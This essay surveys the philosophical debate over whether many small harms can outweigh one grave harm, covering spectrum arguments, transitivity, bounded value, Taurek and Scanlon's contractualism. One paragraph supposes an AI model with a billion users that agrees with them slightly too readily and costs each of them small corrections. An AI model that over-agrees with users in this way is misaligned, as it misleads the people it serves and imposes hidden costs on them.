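# Whether many tiny harms can outweigh one grave harm, and what follows for mild AI model tendencies repeated at scale

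## The question of many small harms against one large harm

In moral philosophy, aggregation means combining the harms or benefits to different people into a total that helps determine what to do. Health services aggregate when they rank treatments by how much good each does for the money, and most people reason similarly when a rescue boat can reach either five swimmers or one. Philosophers disagree about the limits of aggregation, most sharply when the choice is between tiny harms to very many people and one person's loss of nearly everything.

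Discussions of this question usually begin with two imaginary choices. In the first, an agent can save either one person from death or many people from paraplegia, paralysis of the legs. In the second, the agent can either save one person from death or spare any number of people a mild headache. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, set the number of people facing paraplegia at a thousand. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, leaves the number open in both choices and makes the agent a health manager with a fixed budget. The person facing death is a young adult with appendicitis who will live a full and healthy life if treated, and each headache lasts a day. For each choice, Voorhoeve asks whether there is any number of people for whose sake the manager should let the young adult die.

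Philosophers commonly report that most people want to save the many in the first choice and the one in the second. Survey evidence supports each judgement on its own better than it supports the two together. In a British sample, Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) found that 71 per cent would not prioritise any number of cures for a minor nail disease over saving 100 lives, and only 13 per cent said the same about cures for paraplegia, but no more than a third gave the whole pattern of answers.

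Both answers seem sensible separately, but they are hard to reconcile. Saving the thousand implies that a greater number of people can make up for a smaller harm to each, and refusing to trade the one life for any number of headaches seems to deny this. Treating death as infinitely bad does not remove the tension. As Steuwer points out in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, no number of lesser harms could then outweigh a death, not even cases of paraplegia, so we would have to give up the first answer. Both kinds of judgement also arise in cases that don't involve death. In *The Relevance View*, Mann (2026) compares one broken arm with a million broken fingers, where adding up the harms seems entirely proper. Steuwer thinks that paraplegia or excruciating pain, like death, should take priority over any number of mild, passing headaches.

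### Claims, strength and relevance

Writers on these cases mostly talk of claims, meaning people's moral demands to be spared a harm. Someone with nothing at stake has no claim, and claims compete when the agent cannot meet them all. A claim is stronger the more the person would lose without help and the worse off she would then be. These two measures can conflict, so the worst-off person does not always have the strongest claim, as Voorhoeve notes. For example, a healthy pianist about to lose both hands may have a stronger claim than a man with a grave lifelong illness who could be cured of a cough, even if he will be worse off than the pianist no matter who is helped.

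A weaker claim is relevant to a competing stronger one if it is strong enough, by comparison, to count against it. A headache may be relevant to a sore throat but not to a death. Kneer and Viehoff explain that an irrelevant claim still has worth in itself. If nobody is dying, people with headaches have a good claim to aspirin, and only the presence of a much stronger claim cancels it.

### Three families of answer

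On full aggregation, enough small harms to many people can outweigh any harm to one person. If the grave harm has size *a* and each small harm has size *b*, then *n* small harms outweigh the grave one once *n* exceeds *a*/*b*. So long as *b* is above zero, there is always such a number. Luptakova and Voorhoeve work through an example in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, a unit in which a year in full health counts as one. Suppose an ailment takes a thousandth of a QALY from each year of a person's life between twenty and eighty. Over those sixty years she loses 0.06 QALYs, while someone who dies at twenty loses sixty. A thousand cases of the ailment therefore weigh exactly as much as the death, and 1,001 cases outweigh it.

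Utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise total well-being, is the main example of full aggregation, and Alastair Norcross is among the philosophers who accept its implication that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Other theories also aggregate fully. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, and some egalitarians do the same because they also want to reduce inequality. In the standard versions of both theories this extra weight is finite, so it changes how many small harms it takes to outweigh a large one, but enough of them still can. A Norwegian committee on health priorities proposed counting a QALY three times as much for someone with a large health burden as for someone with a small one. The ailment in the example would then need three thousand cases to match the death.

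Anti-aggregation is the view that one may not sum harms to different people. Instead, one compares two people's claims to help at a time, a method philosophers call pairwise comparison, and satisfies the strongest claim. A person facing death has a stronger claim than any one person facing paraplegia, so on this view one should save the person facing death whether ten people or ten million face paraplegia.

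On partial aggregation, smaller harms add up against a larger one only when they are close enough to it in size. In its best-known form, the relevance view, the agent ignores irrelevant claims and sums the relevant ones. Much of the later debate starts from Voorhoeve's formulation of this view in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). Tomlin, in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), calls "pure" and "limited" aggregation what others call full and partial aggregation.

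| View | One death or a thousand cases of paraplegia | One death or any number of mild headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Prevent the paraplegia | Prevent the headaches, once there are enough of them |
| Anti-aggregation | Save the one | Save the one |
| Partial aggregation | Prevent the paraplegia | Save the one |

The definitions of full and partial aggregation don't by themselves produce the verdicts on paraplegia. Both kinds of aggregator must also judge that a thousand cases are enough to outweigh one death, and partial aggregators must add that paraplegia is close enough to death to count. Voorhoeve reports that Frances Kamm, who gave one of the early statements of partial aggregation, argues that it is not close enough in every context. A fourth combination is logically possible, which is to prevent the headaches rather than save the life, but save the life rather than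 prevent the paraplegia. None of the familiar theories of distributive justice supports it.

The difference between the first row and the third has mattered in practice. In 1990 a commission in the American state of Oregon proposed to rank treatments under Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, by their cost per QALY. Capping teeth ranked above treating appendicitis that would otherwise kill the patient, and Oregon abandoned the ranking after a public outcry. The common diagnosis, as Voorhoeve (2018) describes it in *Balancing small against large burdens*, is that the commission should have counted each QALY for more when it went to someone gravely ill. Even with heavier weights, however, capping teeth would still rank higher if the appendicitis operation cost enough per QALY. Voorhoeve suggests that many people were instead objecting to the idea that enough very small burdens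 could outweigh a few very large ones, and no finite weight would meet that objection.

### Which outcome is worse, what one ought to do, and what one can justify

Arguments about the headaches often treat separate questions as one. Whether a billion headaches are worse than one death is a question about outcomes. It would make sense even if nobody could prevent either, just as we can ask which of two past epidemics was worse. Larry Temkin's version of partial aggregation is also about outcomes. He thinks that almost any number of people with a slight cold or a short headache is a less bad outcome than fifty people with quadriplegia or severe psychosis.

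Kamm, Voorhoeve and most others in the debate are mainly concerned with what an agent ought to do, which is a separate question from which outcome is better. Voorhoeve observes that a person can coherently believe that curing a vast number of harmless cysts would produce more total benefit than saving ten lives, and also that it would be wrong to choose the cysts. According to Tomlin, someone might also hold Temkin's view about which outcomes are worse while being a consequentialist about action, always required to bring about the best available outcome. Tomlin also warns against reading too much into a verdict about whom to save. Someone who thinks that we ought to prevent the headaches need not think that we may kill a person to prevent them, or that the person must give up her own life to do so.

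The choice between these two questions also affects how much a theory has to give up. Most philosophers assume that an outcome which is better than a second one must also be better than anything worse than the second. Tomlin thinks that partial aggregators who make claims about outcomes must deny this, which he regards as a serious problem. He sees a much smaller problem for those who make claims only about what one ought to choose, because that may depend on which two options are available.

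Another consideration is what the agent can justify to each person affected. She must imagine explaining her decision to everyone she did not help, one at a time, without telling any of them that the total came out better. Justification to each person is central to contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. The theory draws on an idea philosophers call the separateness of persons. A painful operation may be worth it to me because I get the healthy years afterwards, but another person's healthy years do not make up for my pain in that way.

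Steuwer applies this test to the headache case. The person who is dying has every reason to want the agent to save her. People may give their own interests some extra weight, but nobody may cure her own headache and leave a stranger to die. Someone left with a headache therefore has no ground for complaint when the agent declines to make that choice for her, so every standpoint favours saving the one. If the smaller harm is paraplegia instead, plausibly nobody has to give up the use of her legs to save a stranger's life. Each person facing paraplegia can then press her claim, so the standpoints conflict and the agent needs some way to resolve this.

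Someone who asks for justification to each person need not be an anti-aggregationist. Steuwer is not one, and Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues from the same starting point for a form of partial aggregation, claiming to "make the numbers count without directly counting the numbers". Much of the dispute is about the order of explanation. A utilitarian works out what one ought to do from which outcome is worse, whereas a contractualist works it out from what one can justify to each person. Even if they agree on the cases, either could still be wrong about the order.

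### What the standard cases assume

The two choices are artificial by design, and their simplifications do a good deal of work.

Each small harm in the question is noticeable. Luptakova and Voorhoeve described the nail disease in their study as causing minor but "still appreciable" discomfort. In an earlier survey, Cowell and colleagues asked students whether a large enough gain for one poor person would justify taking a pound from every rich person, however many there were. Voorhoeve objects that a pound may make no appreciable difference to a rich person's well-being. Someone who answers yes may therefore think that losing a pound is no harm at all, rather than that real but small harms do not add up.

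The outcomes in this case are certain, so the one person will die without help and no headache will lead to anything worse. Real ailments are less predictable. Voorhoeve gives the example of a cold, which can develop into a life-threatening lung infection. In a large enough population a few colds will do so, and there will then be grave harms on both sides of the choice. Certainty also rules out a lottery that gives each group some chance of rescue.

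Kneer and Viehoff stipulate that everyone is equally well off apart from the ailment in question, that all are equally deserving, and that the agent has no special duty to anyone, such as a doctor might have to her own patient. They also exclude deliberately inflicted harm, and Voorhoeve considers only public action against naturally occurring harms. The agent in these cases did not cause the harm and is deciding only whom to help.

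Finally, the agent cannot help everyone. Luptakova and Voorhoeve told their respondents that the whole budget had to go to one treatment or the other and that patients could not get treated any other way. Without some such condition, the claims would not conflict. The standard cases also have just two groups, and everyone within a group faces the same harm. Tomlin holds that this uniformity hides the most serious problems for the relevance view, since in real hospitals even patients with the same condition suffer from it to different degrees.

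Suppose an AI assistant has a billion users and agrees with them slightly too readily. This is a model tendency, a systematic pattern that appears across many conversations. Each user loses one minute a year fixing a small mistake that the assistant should have questioned, and together they lose about 1,900 years annually. Suppose too that, before the next release, the developer has time either to correct this tendency or to repair a rare fault that would gravely injure one user, but not both. The choice resembles the one between the death and the headaches, with lost minutes in place of headaches, but several of the standard assumptions no longer hold. Many users will never notice the lost minute. Nobody knows beforehand which user the rare fault would injure, or whether it would injure only one. And both harms come from the developer's own product, whereas the standard case involves a bystander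 with a limited supply of medicine.

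## The case for adding up all harms

Most people who refuse to trade a life for any number of headaches accept smaller trades of the same sort. They think it is worse for billions of people to have a headache than for one person to sprain an ankle, and worse for a great many people to sprain an ankle than for one person to break an ankle. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that anyone who accepts enough of these trades must, to be consistent, also accept that enough headaches are worse than a death. He joins judgements about pairs of fairly similar harms into a chain, which philosophers call a spectrum argument, and does not start by assuming that harms are quantities to be summed. The argument is forceful because critics of full aggregation share most of the judgements it uses.

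### The chain from a death to a headache

Norcross wants to refute the claim that any number of fairly minor headaches is less bad than one premature death. He starts with a more extreme claim, that anything worse than a headache is worse than any number of headaches. Almost nobody would accept this, because one mild ankle sprain would then be worse than billions of headaches. So enough headaches can outweigh at least some harms that are worse than a headache. The same reasoning leads from a sprained ankle to a broken one and on to graver injuries, until we reach some severe mutilation which, if enough people suffered it, would be worse than a single death. Read from the top down, the argument has two premises:

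1. One death is less bad than some number of mutilations, which are less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser harms, and so on through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches.
2. "Worse than" is transitive: when one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is also worse than the third.

It follows that some number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

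Norcross also gives a version with only two links. One death is less bad than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are less bad than ten billion mild headaches. By transitivity, one death is less bad than ten billion mild headaches. That is 10,000 headaches for each broken leg. Someone who thinks 10,000 is too few can choose a higher number, and the chain will end with more headaches. To reject the conclusion, she would have to hold that no number is high enough. That position is harder to defend for the longer chain, where each harm is only a little less bad than the one before.

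The conclusion ranks two outcomes, and for the consequentialists Norcross is writing for, that ranking settles what one may do. He accepts that, on their view, one may kill an innocent person to prevent enough headaches. Other people can accept the ranking and still refuse to kill, but the conclusion is hard to accept even when nobody is killed. Norcross imagines Fred, who is hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for an outbreak of one-hour headaches in a neighbouring town when he passes a baby drowning in a pond. Leaving the baby to drown seems just as hard to defend as killing, however many people live in the town. To make the conclusion easier to accept, Norcross points out that most of us accept extra road deaths for the sake of higher speed limits. His *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998) adds an argument from small risks of death.

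### Whether the chain reaches a headache

Some statements of the first premise leave a gap in the argument. Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, lives and value*, takes the argument to rest on continuity, the principle that for every bad thing there is a less bad thing, enough of which would outweigh it. Together with transitivity, continuity seems to imply that enough headaches would outweigh a death. Dorsey rejects that conclusion and therefore gives up continuity. Broome (2010), in *No Argument against the Continuity of Value*, replies that Dorsey did not need to, because the inference is invalid. A series of ever lesser harms can go on forever without reaching a headache.

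Carlson (2005), in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, gives a formula for such a series. Let *x* be the intensity of an extreme pain and *y* the intensity of a very mild one, with *x* more than twice *y*. The pains in the series have the intensities

*z* = *y* + *x*/*n*, for *n* = 2, 3, 4 and so on.

If *x* is 100 and *y* is 1, the series begins with about 51, 34 and 26, and falls to about 1.1 when *n* is 1,000. Every pain in the series has a milder one after it, but none is as mild as 1. So enough of each pain might outweigh the one before it, even though no amount of pain at 1 could outweigh the pain at 100.

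Broome calls this mistake the continuum fallacy. He also finds it in Larry Temkin's work, and credits Binmore and Voorhoeve with identifying it there. The same objection applies to Norcross's claim that, for each misfortune short of the worst, there is a worse one that enough cases of the lesser can outweigh. The steps up from a headache could also keep getting smaller and never reach a death.

The objection does not apply to a finite chain. If the harms run from a death at the top to a headache at the bottom, and every link holds, then by transitivity enough headaches outweigh a death. The steps must not keep shrinking towards nothing. If each step reduces the intensity by a fifth, for instance, twenty-one steps take it from 100 to below 1. In *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, Pummer (2017) therefore uses one fixed definition of a "slight" difference throughout.

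Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, writes out part of a list of progressively milder harms, from death through serious migraines on seven days a week, then six, then five, down to a barely noticeable headache that lasts one minute and never returns. The author of such a list must defend every link between one harm and the next. Schönherr's abbreviated version skips the harms between death and daily migraines, where someone who thinks death is unlike any other harm would expect a link to fail.

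### A break in the chain

Anyone who accepts a finite chain and transitivity but rejects the conclusion must deny one of the links. They must hold that, somewhere in the chain, enough people suffering one harm is worse than any number of people suffering the next, slightly lesser harm.

Norcross argues that if the break came at death, the obvious place for it, one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He doubts that anyone who thinks seriously about this can believe it, and he finds a break at a lesser harm even less plausible.

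On Schönherr's account, Dorsey nevertheless draws the line lower, between harms that interfere with a person's global projects, the major plans and relationships that shape her life, and harms that do not. On this view, one harm that defeats such a project is worse than any number of harms that leave people's projects intact. This gives the right answer about deaths and headaches, but Schönherr thinks it fails for harms close to the line. In one example, Bob wants above all to be a trombonist, but its noise gives him terrible headaches, so he takes up the flute, his second choice. Dorsey's view seems to imply that Bob's loss of the trombone is worse than a million people having serious migraines for a month, provided none of them has to give up a project.

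Dorsey could redraw the line so that only the loss of all one's projects counts. One person losing every project would then be worse than billions of people each losing all but one, which is no easier to believe. The vagueness of the word "project" does not help Dorsey either, because in Schönherr's examples it is clear which side of the line each harm falls on.

Pummer has a more general objection. Suppose, to borrow from Schönherr's list, that enough people with migraines on three days a week could outweigh a death, but no number of people with migraines on two days a week could. One extra day a week would then determine whether the migraines could ever add up to something worse than a death. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity: a slight difference in one respect makes a radical difference in another. His example concerns the intensity and duration of pain within one life, but he thinks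 the point also applies to the severity of harms and the number of people who suffer them.

Some sharp boundaries are easy to explain. Pummer (2022), in *Sorites on What Matters*, mentions the voting age. Someone gains the vote on her eighteenth birthday only because a law attaches the right to that day. In other cases a small change causes larger ones, as when a feather tips a balanced scale and sets off a row of dominoes. Neither explanation would apply to a sharp boundary between three days of migraine and two.

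Several philosophers reply that the spectrum argument is a version of the sorites, an old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet if we keep removing grains we end up with a single grain, which is not a heap. We don't conclude that a single grain is a heap, so perhaps we shouldn't conclude that headaches can outweigh a death. Derek Parfit rejected the comparison, arguing that each step in a spectrum argument makes things better or worse, whereas each step in the sorites seems to make no difference.

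Pummer thinks Parfit's answer is not enough, because one can restate the spectrum argument in the same form as the sorites. He prefers to ask what the boundary would divide. If we decide that a heap must have at least a thousand grains, we have only chosen between two descriptions of the same sand, but whether some number of migraines is worse than a death does not seem to be a choice of description.

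Andersson and Werkmäster (2026), in *Resilience and Sorites in the Normative Domain and Beyond*, are more hopeful about sharp boundaries. They suggest that a boundary may result from a gradual decline in what they call resilience, roughly how well a verdict withstands changes in the case, and that this makes a precise cut-off less surprising. Even if they are right, it would be hard to explain to people with migraines on two days a week why no number of such migraines could ever outweigh a graver harm.

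### Harms that nobody can compare

Norcross argues that opponents of killing one person to prevent a vast number of headaches cannot defend their view by calling the death and the headaches incomparable, meaning that neither is worse and they are not even roughly equal. If an act is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, then killing the person and letting the headaches continue are both wrong. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, then both are permissible. Either way, the two options have the same moral status, but opponents of the killing think that it is wrong and that letting the headaches continue is right.

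Some philosophers also doubt that any outcomes are incomparable. Broome thinks that in the apparent examples it is vague which outcome is better, though Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, finds Broome's main premise dubious. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The Case for Comparability*, argue from the way gradable words such as "bad" work. They claim that if two things are both bad to some degree, one must be at least as bad as the other.

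A critic of Norcross could instead place incomparability partway down the chain, saying that past a certain point, no number of the slightly lesser harms is worse than the harms before them, but at most incomparable with them. Pummer considers the same move for pain and finds it only slightly less implausible than an ordinary break in the chain. A small drop in severity would still cancel the effect of any increase in numbers.

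### Giving up transitivity

The remaining premise is transitivity. The best-known argument against it comes from an example that Stuart Rachels devised and Temkin developed. The example starts with a very long life that includes two years of excruciating torture. The next life includes four years of slightly less intense pain, the one after that includes eight years of pain slightly milder still, and so on until the pain is no worse than a hangnail. Each life seems worse than the one before. Yet most people would choose the life with the hangnail pain over the life with two years of torture. If all these judgements are correct, "worse than" is not transitive. Temkin thinks they give us strong reason to doubt transitivity, but he also sees strong reason to keep it and does not finally reject it.

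Temkin suggests that transitivity could fail because the value of an outcome may depend on what we compare it with. If every outcome had a fixed amount of goodness, we could rank them all in the ordinary way, but perhaps different considerations matter in different comparisons. For example, duration matters a great deal when we compare torture with slightly milder pain, but hardly matters when we compare torture with a hangnail.

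Norcross shows what this would mean in practice. A trolley with three cars is heading for a three-way fork. If the driver does nothing, one car will go down each track, killing one person on the left, breaking the legs of a million people in the middle, and giving ten billion people on the right mild headaches. He can press a button to send all three cars down a single track of his choice, so that only the people on that track suffer. Suppose he believes that one death is less bad than a million broken legs, which are less bad than ten billion headaches, which are less bad than one death. Doing nothing is clearly the worst option. But if he chooses the left track, he should have chosen the right; if he chooses the right, he should have chosen the middle; and if he chooses the middle, he should have chosen the left. So if he must always do what is best, none of his options is permissible.

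The trolley case shows that giving up transitivity causes problems, but it doesn't show that transitivity is true. Those problems also arise mainly for people who rank outcomes and act on the ranking, rather than for those who make claims only about what one ought to choose.

Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, identifies a further problem with giving up transitivity. Some spectrum arguments start with a good outcome and end with a bad one, even though each step is meant to be an improvement. A person who accepts every step has to give up both transitivity and the seemingly obvious principle that any outcome better than a good one is also good.

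Pummer replies differently, arguing that giving up transitivity may not block the conclusion. He restates the argument so that it compares everything with the same fixed harm. Adapted to deaths and headaches, his version starts from the premise that two deaths are worse than one. It then adds that if some number of people suffering a given harm is worse than that one death, some larger number suffering a slightly lesser harm is also worse than that one death. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that some number of headaches is worse than one death, without relying on transitivity.

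To resist this argument, a critic would have to claim that a large increase in numbers makes up for a slight drop in severity when we compare neighbouring harms, but not when we compare each of them with a death. Pummer finds this very implausible. Temkin's view about comparisons would allow it, though, so people who already accept that view can answer the argument. Pummer concludes that the chain gives us only a weak reason to doubt transitivity.

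Li (2006), in *Can Many Headaches Morally Outweigh a Human Life?*, rejects transitivity for a different reason. He says we can judge that a hundred people in a condition nearly as bad as death outweigh one death because we treat the condition as if it were death and then compare the numbers of people. This is an approximation, and approximations do not remain accurate when we chain them together. Li is right that if one condition is nearly as bad as death, and a second is nearly as bad as the first, the second may not be nearly as bad as death. But the chain joins verdicts that one group's harms outweigh another's, rather than statements about which conditions are nearly as bad as others. If every verdict is true, it does not matter that we reached each of them by approximating. Li's point is therefore better understood as a reason to doubt some of the verdicts than as a reason to reject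 transitivity.

### If each further headache adds less

Full aggregators count the millionth headache as just as bad as the first. On a bounded view of value, by contrast, each further headache adds less than the one before, and the total never passes a fixed limit. One simple formula for the badness of *n* headaches is

*B*(*n*) = *L*(1 − *r*ⁿ),

where *L* is the limit and *r* is a number between 0 and 1. When *n* people already have headaches, one more adds *L*(1 − *r*)*r*ⁿ, which shrinks as *n* grows. If *L* is smaller than the badness of a death, no number of headaches can outweigh a death, although every headache makes things worse.

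Suppose that a death has a badness of 1,000,000, one broken leg has a badness of 100, and the first headache has a badness of 1. Suppose also that broken legs follow the same kind of formula as headaches, with a limit of 2,000,000 for broken legs and 500,000 for headaches. A million broken legs then have a total badness of almost 2,000,000, so they are worse than a death, as Norcross says. A little over a hundred headaches are worse than one broken leg, but no number of headaches is worse than a million broken legs. The chain therefore breaks between broken legs and headaches. This break is gentler than Dorsey's, because headaches can outweigh a few broken legs but not a large number of them.

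The drawback is that the badness of a new headache depends on how many strangers already have one. With these figures, once ten million people have headaches, giving headaches to another billion people adds about a thousandth of the badness that the first headache added, even though each of the billion is in as much pain as the first sufferer was.

It is also unclear which strangers to count. If we include everyone who has ever had a headache, the total is already so close to the limit that today's headaches barely matter, even when the only alternative to curing them is doing nothing. If we include only the people this choice affects, each headache counts for more when we treat people in small groups than when we treat them all together. Partial aggregation avoids this problem because it sets small claims aside only when they compete with much stronger ones.

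Temkin has suggested something similar for pain. On his scale, the badness of a hangnail can never exceed 1, however long it lasts, while two years of torture score 7. Norcross points out that this conflicts with Temkin's sequence. If each life in it is worse than the last, the scores must rise from 7 at every step, so the hangnail at the end must score more than 7. Temkin must therefore give up either the limit or the claim that each life is worse than the last.

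Pummer also rejects a limit on how bad a long pain can be because of an example he credits to Caspar Hare. You must choose between two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, on heads you die immediately, and on tails you suffer some pain for *n* years and then die. In the second, on heads you eat a candy bar and then die, and on tails you suffer the same pain for many times *n* years and then die. Surely, if the second period of pain is long enough, you should take the first gamble. But if there is a limit to how bad a long pain can be, then once *n* is large, no increase in the pain's length could be bad enough to outweigh an even chance of a candy bar.

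### Doubts about very large numbers

Full aggregators can also accept the chain and explain away our resistance to its conclusion. Broome, Norcross and others argue that we should not trust our intuitions about cases with very large numbers, because we cannot imagine such numbers. One version of the torture example compares two years of torture with a hangnail that lasts 32 million years. Two years is the same fraction of 32 million years as 2.6 minutes is of an eighty-year life. Norcross suspects that we think of the torture as taking up a sizeable part of a normal life and so give it too much weight. We also give the hangnail too little weight, since few of us can imagine having one for even a few years. Something similar may happen with ten billion headaches. We picture a crowd, and the picture hardly changes if we are told that the crowd is a thousand times larger.

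The best reply is to test the intuition with smaller numbers. Temkin proposes a scale on which excruciating torture has an intensity of 100, a moderately uncomfortable limp 11 and a mild hangnail 1. If each step reduces the intensity by a fifth and doubles the duration, ten steps lead from two days of torture to about five and a half years with the limp. That duration is easy to imagine, and Temkin still thinks the two days of torture are worse. Norcross objects to the scale. He judges that the pain of tearing his ankle ligaments was far more than nine times as bad as the limp he had while recovering. Torture would be many times worse again. A realistic scale would therefore need more steps, which would make the durations unimaginably long again.

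Distrust of large numbers can also count against the chain. The claim that ten billion headaches are worse than a million broken legs involves numbers as large as any in the conclusion, so it is not obvious why we should trust one and not the other. A full aggregator can answer by making the change gradually, much as Pummer suggests replacing an intense pain with longer, milder pain one per cent at a time. The aggregator trades one broken leg for 10,000 headaches, then another, until a million broken legs have become ten billion headaches. We can reasonably judge any single trade. But the procedure works only if each trade makes things worse no matter how many headaches there already are, which the bounded view denies. Much of the case for full aggregation therefore depends on whether the number of strangers with headaches can affect how bad it is for one more person to have one.

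Norcross also has an argument that does not rely on enormous numbers. He imagines fifty years of tasteless food, unfulfilling relationships, tedious work, uncomfortable clothes, a draughty one-room flat and a constant hangnail. Such a life might well not be worth living. If so, it is worse than a very long and mostly happy life that includes two years of torture but is worth living overall. Enough minor miseries can then outweigh torture, even if none of them is anything like it. Norcross admits that this does not prove that hangnails alone could outweigh torture. The miseries in his example also all fall on one person, so someone who stresses the separateness of persons can agree with him about that life but deny that the same miseries would add up if each fell on a different person.

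## The case for comparing people one at a time

Philosophers who compare claims one at a time begin by distinguishing a trade-off within one life from one between two people. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, illustrates the difference with two families, an example inspired by Thomas Nagel. The first family has one child, who has a painful disability and can get treatment only if the family moves to the city, away from the child's friends and the pleasures of the countryside. The parents may decide simply by asking whether the child would gain more than it would lose. The second family has two children. Moving would get the disabled one treated, but the healthy one would bear the losses, so comparing totals no longer seems enough. Steuwer thinks the parents may plausibly move even if the healthy child would lose somewhat more than the disabled child would gain.

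### The separateness of persons

John Rawls gave the point its famous form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person may reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this principle from one person to a whole society. They can do this by picturing an impartial spectator who imagines living everyone's life and lets the good parts make up for the bad. Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

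Nagel had made a similar objection in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that we can't treat one person's bad life like a bad period within a longer life, because that person has no other life. In later work he proposed that we put ourselves in each person's position separately and look for the option that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. This is a basic form of pairwise comparison, though Nagel doubted that it was a complete solution.

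Some utilitarians accept the separateness of persons. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought the distinction between persons fundamental, but denied that the case for utilitarianism depended on treating society as one person. Steuwer therefore distinguishes between requiring arguments to respect the separateness of persons and requiring principles to do so. Someone who defends utilitarianism by imagining all lives as one long life breaks the first requirement, but another utilitarian may have a defence that meets it. To rule out the principle, a critic must show that no argument addressed to separate people could support it. Steuwer thinks no such argument could support any principle that would impose a heavy burden on one person for the sake of minor benefits to very many.

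Derek Parfit, David Brink and others reply that if one person's gain could never justify another's loss, as the objection implies, no one could be morally required to give up anything for a stranger. Pairwise comparison avoids this result. It rules out adding different people's claims together, but a stronger claim can still override a weaker one. A man who must ruin his shoes to pull a child from a pond gets nothing in return, but the child's claim is far stronger than his.

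### Taurek on numbers

John Taurek takes a more radical position in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines that you own a drug that will save either David, whom you know and like, or five strangers who each need a fifth of the dose. Taurek refuses to say that the five deaths would be worse than David's unless someone explains for whom they would be worse. Each death is worse for the person who dies, and no one person suffers all five. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an even chance of survival.

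The writer C. S. Lewis had made a similar argument in 1940. He pointed out that when two people have toothache, nobody feels twice the pain, and concluded that once one person suffers as much as a person can, the universe contains all the suffering it ever could. That conclusion is very hard to believe, but Taurek does not need it. As Steuwer points out, Lewis's claim is about how much suffering there is, whereas Taurek's is about which outcome we should prefer.

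Taurek can also accept that saving more people is better when no one is worse off for it. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, imagines that Aaron and Alex each need half of the drug and Betty needs all of it. Saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone, because it is better for Alex and worse for no one. But on Taurek's view, saving Aaron alone is as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving Aaron and Alex. Transitivity would then make saving Aaron alone as good as saving both men, so Taurek's view conflicts with transitivity.

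Weyma Lübbe tries to remove the conflict by suggesting that saving only Aaron may be worse than saving Betty, because it wastes half the drug and lets Alex die for nothing. Muñoz answers with Taurek's question, asking for whom a pointless death is worse, since Alex loses exactly as much whether or not the death is pointless. Muñoz also describes a case in which Betty needs half the drug and the others need a third each, so that saving Betty alone, Aaron alone, or Aaron and Alex would each waste some of it. The conflict then returns, and Lübbe cannot remove it by appealing to waste. Muñoz concludes that Taurek must give up transitivity, but does not think this refutes Taurek's view.

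### Reasonable rejection

Contractualists can avoid this difficulty by making no claim about which outcome is better. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon instead judges whether an act is wrong by comparing individuals' objections to principles that would permit or forbid it. If one person's objection to a principle permitting the act is stronger than anyone's objection to forbidding it, she can reasonably reject that principle. The act is wrong if every principle that would permit it can be rejected in this way.

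Each objection must concern one person's own well-being, interests or status. People may complain of unfairness as well as harm, but not on behalf of the world. For instance, someone cannot reject a plan to fill the Grand Canyon with rubbish just because the canyon is valuable, but she can object that she would lose the chance to visit it. Zhang notes that this restriction rules out aggregation in two ways. Nobody may cite the total good as part of her own complaint or combine several people's complaints into a larger one. Scanlon considers the restriction central to contractualism and to its difference from utilitarianism.

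### The transmitter room

In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on the arm of a man called Jones. It has crushed his hand and is giving him agonising electric shocks. To free him, the station must turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will get no worse if the station waits until the match ends. Scanlon says we should rescue Jones immediately, whether one million, five million or a hundred million people are watching.

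A full aggregator must disagree once the audience is large enough. If a hundred million viewers each miss fifteen minutes, they lose 25 million hours of football, or about 2,850 years. Suppose an hour of the shocks is a million times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of the match. The combined loss to five million viewers would then be five times as bad as Jones's hour of shocks.

Pairwise comparison weighs Jones's objection against one viewer's at a time. A viewer's strongest objection to a rule of immediate rescue is that she will miss part of the match, perhaps including the winning goal. Jones has a stronger objection to a rule of waiting, because he faces an hour of agony, so he wins the comparison with each viewer. A larger audience means more comparisons, but no viewer in it has a stronger objection than the keenest fan in the smaller one.

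Some readers do not share Scanlon's verdict, or don't think it supports his theory. In a blog post, *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubted that the example would work as an appeal to common moral convictions. In reply, one reader pointed out that Jones is suffering a harm while the viewers are only missing a benefit. Perhaps we side with Jones because preventing harm matters more than providing entertainment. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it does not apply to the choice between preventing one death and preventing any number of headaches. That choice has harms on both sides, and most people still favour preventing the death. Neither example involves risk, and contractualists disagree about how strongly a viewer could object to a tiny chance of a grave harm.

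### One life or five

Pairwise comparison works much less well when the harms are equal. If David and the five all face death, none of the five has a stronger claim than he does, so every comparison is a tie. The method then seems to leave us free to save David or toss Taurek's coin, but most people think we should save the five.

Scanlon tries to reach that verdict without adding up claims. In his argument, two strangers, A and B, are on separate rocks and will die unless rescued, but our boat can reach only one rock. Their claims are equal. If a third stranger, C, were on the rock with B and a principle still let us choose as before, C could object that her presence had made no difference, as though her life had no value. To give her life the same significance as anyone else's, we must let it break the tie. Each further person on B's rock could make the same objection, so we should save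 five people rather than one.

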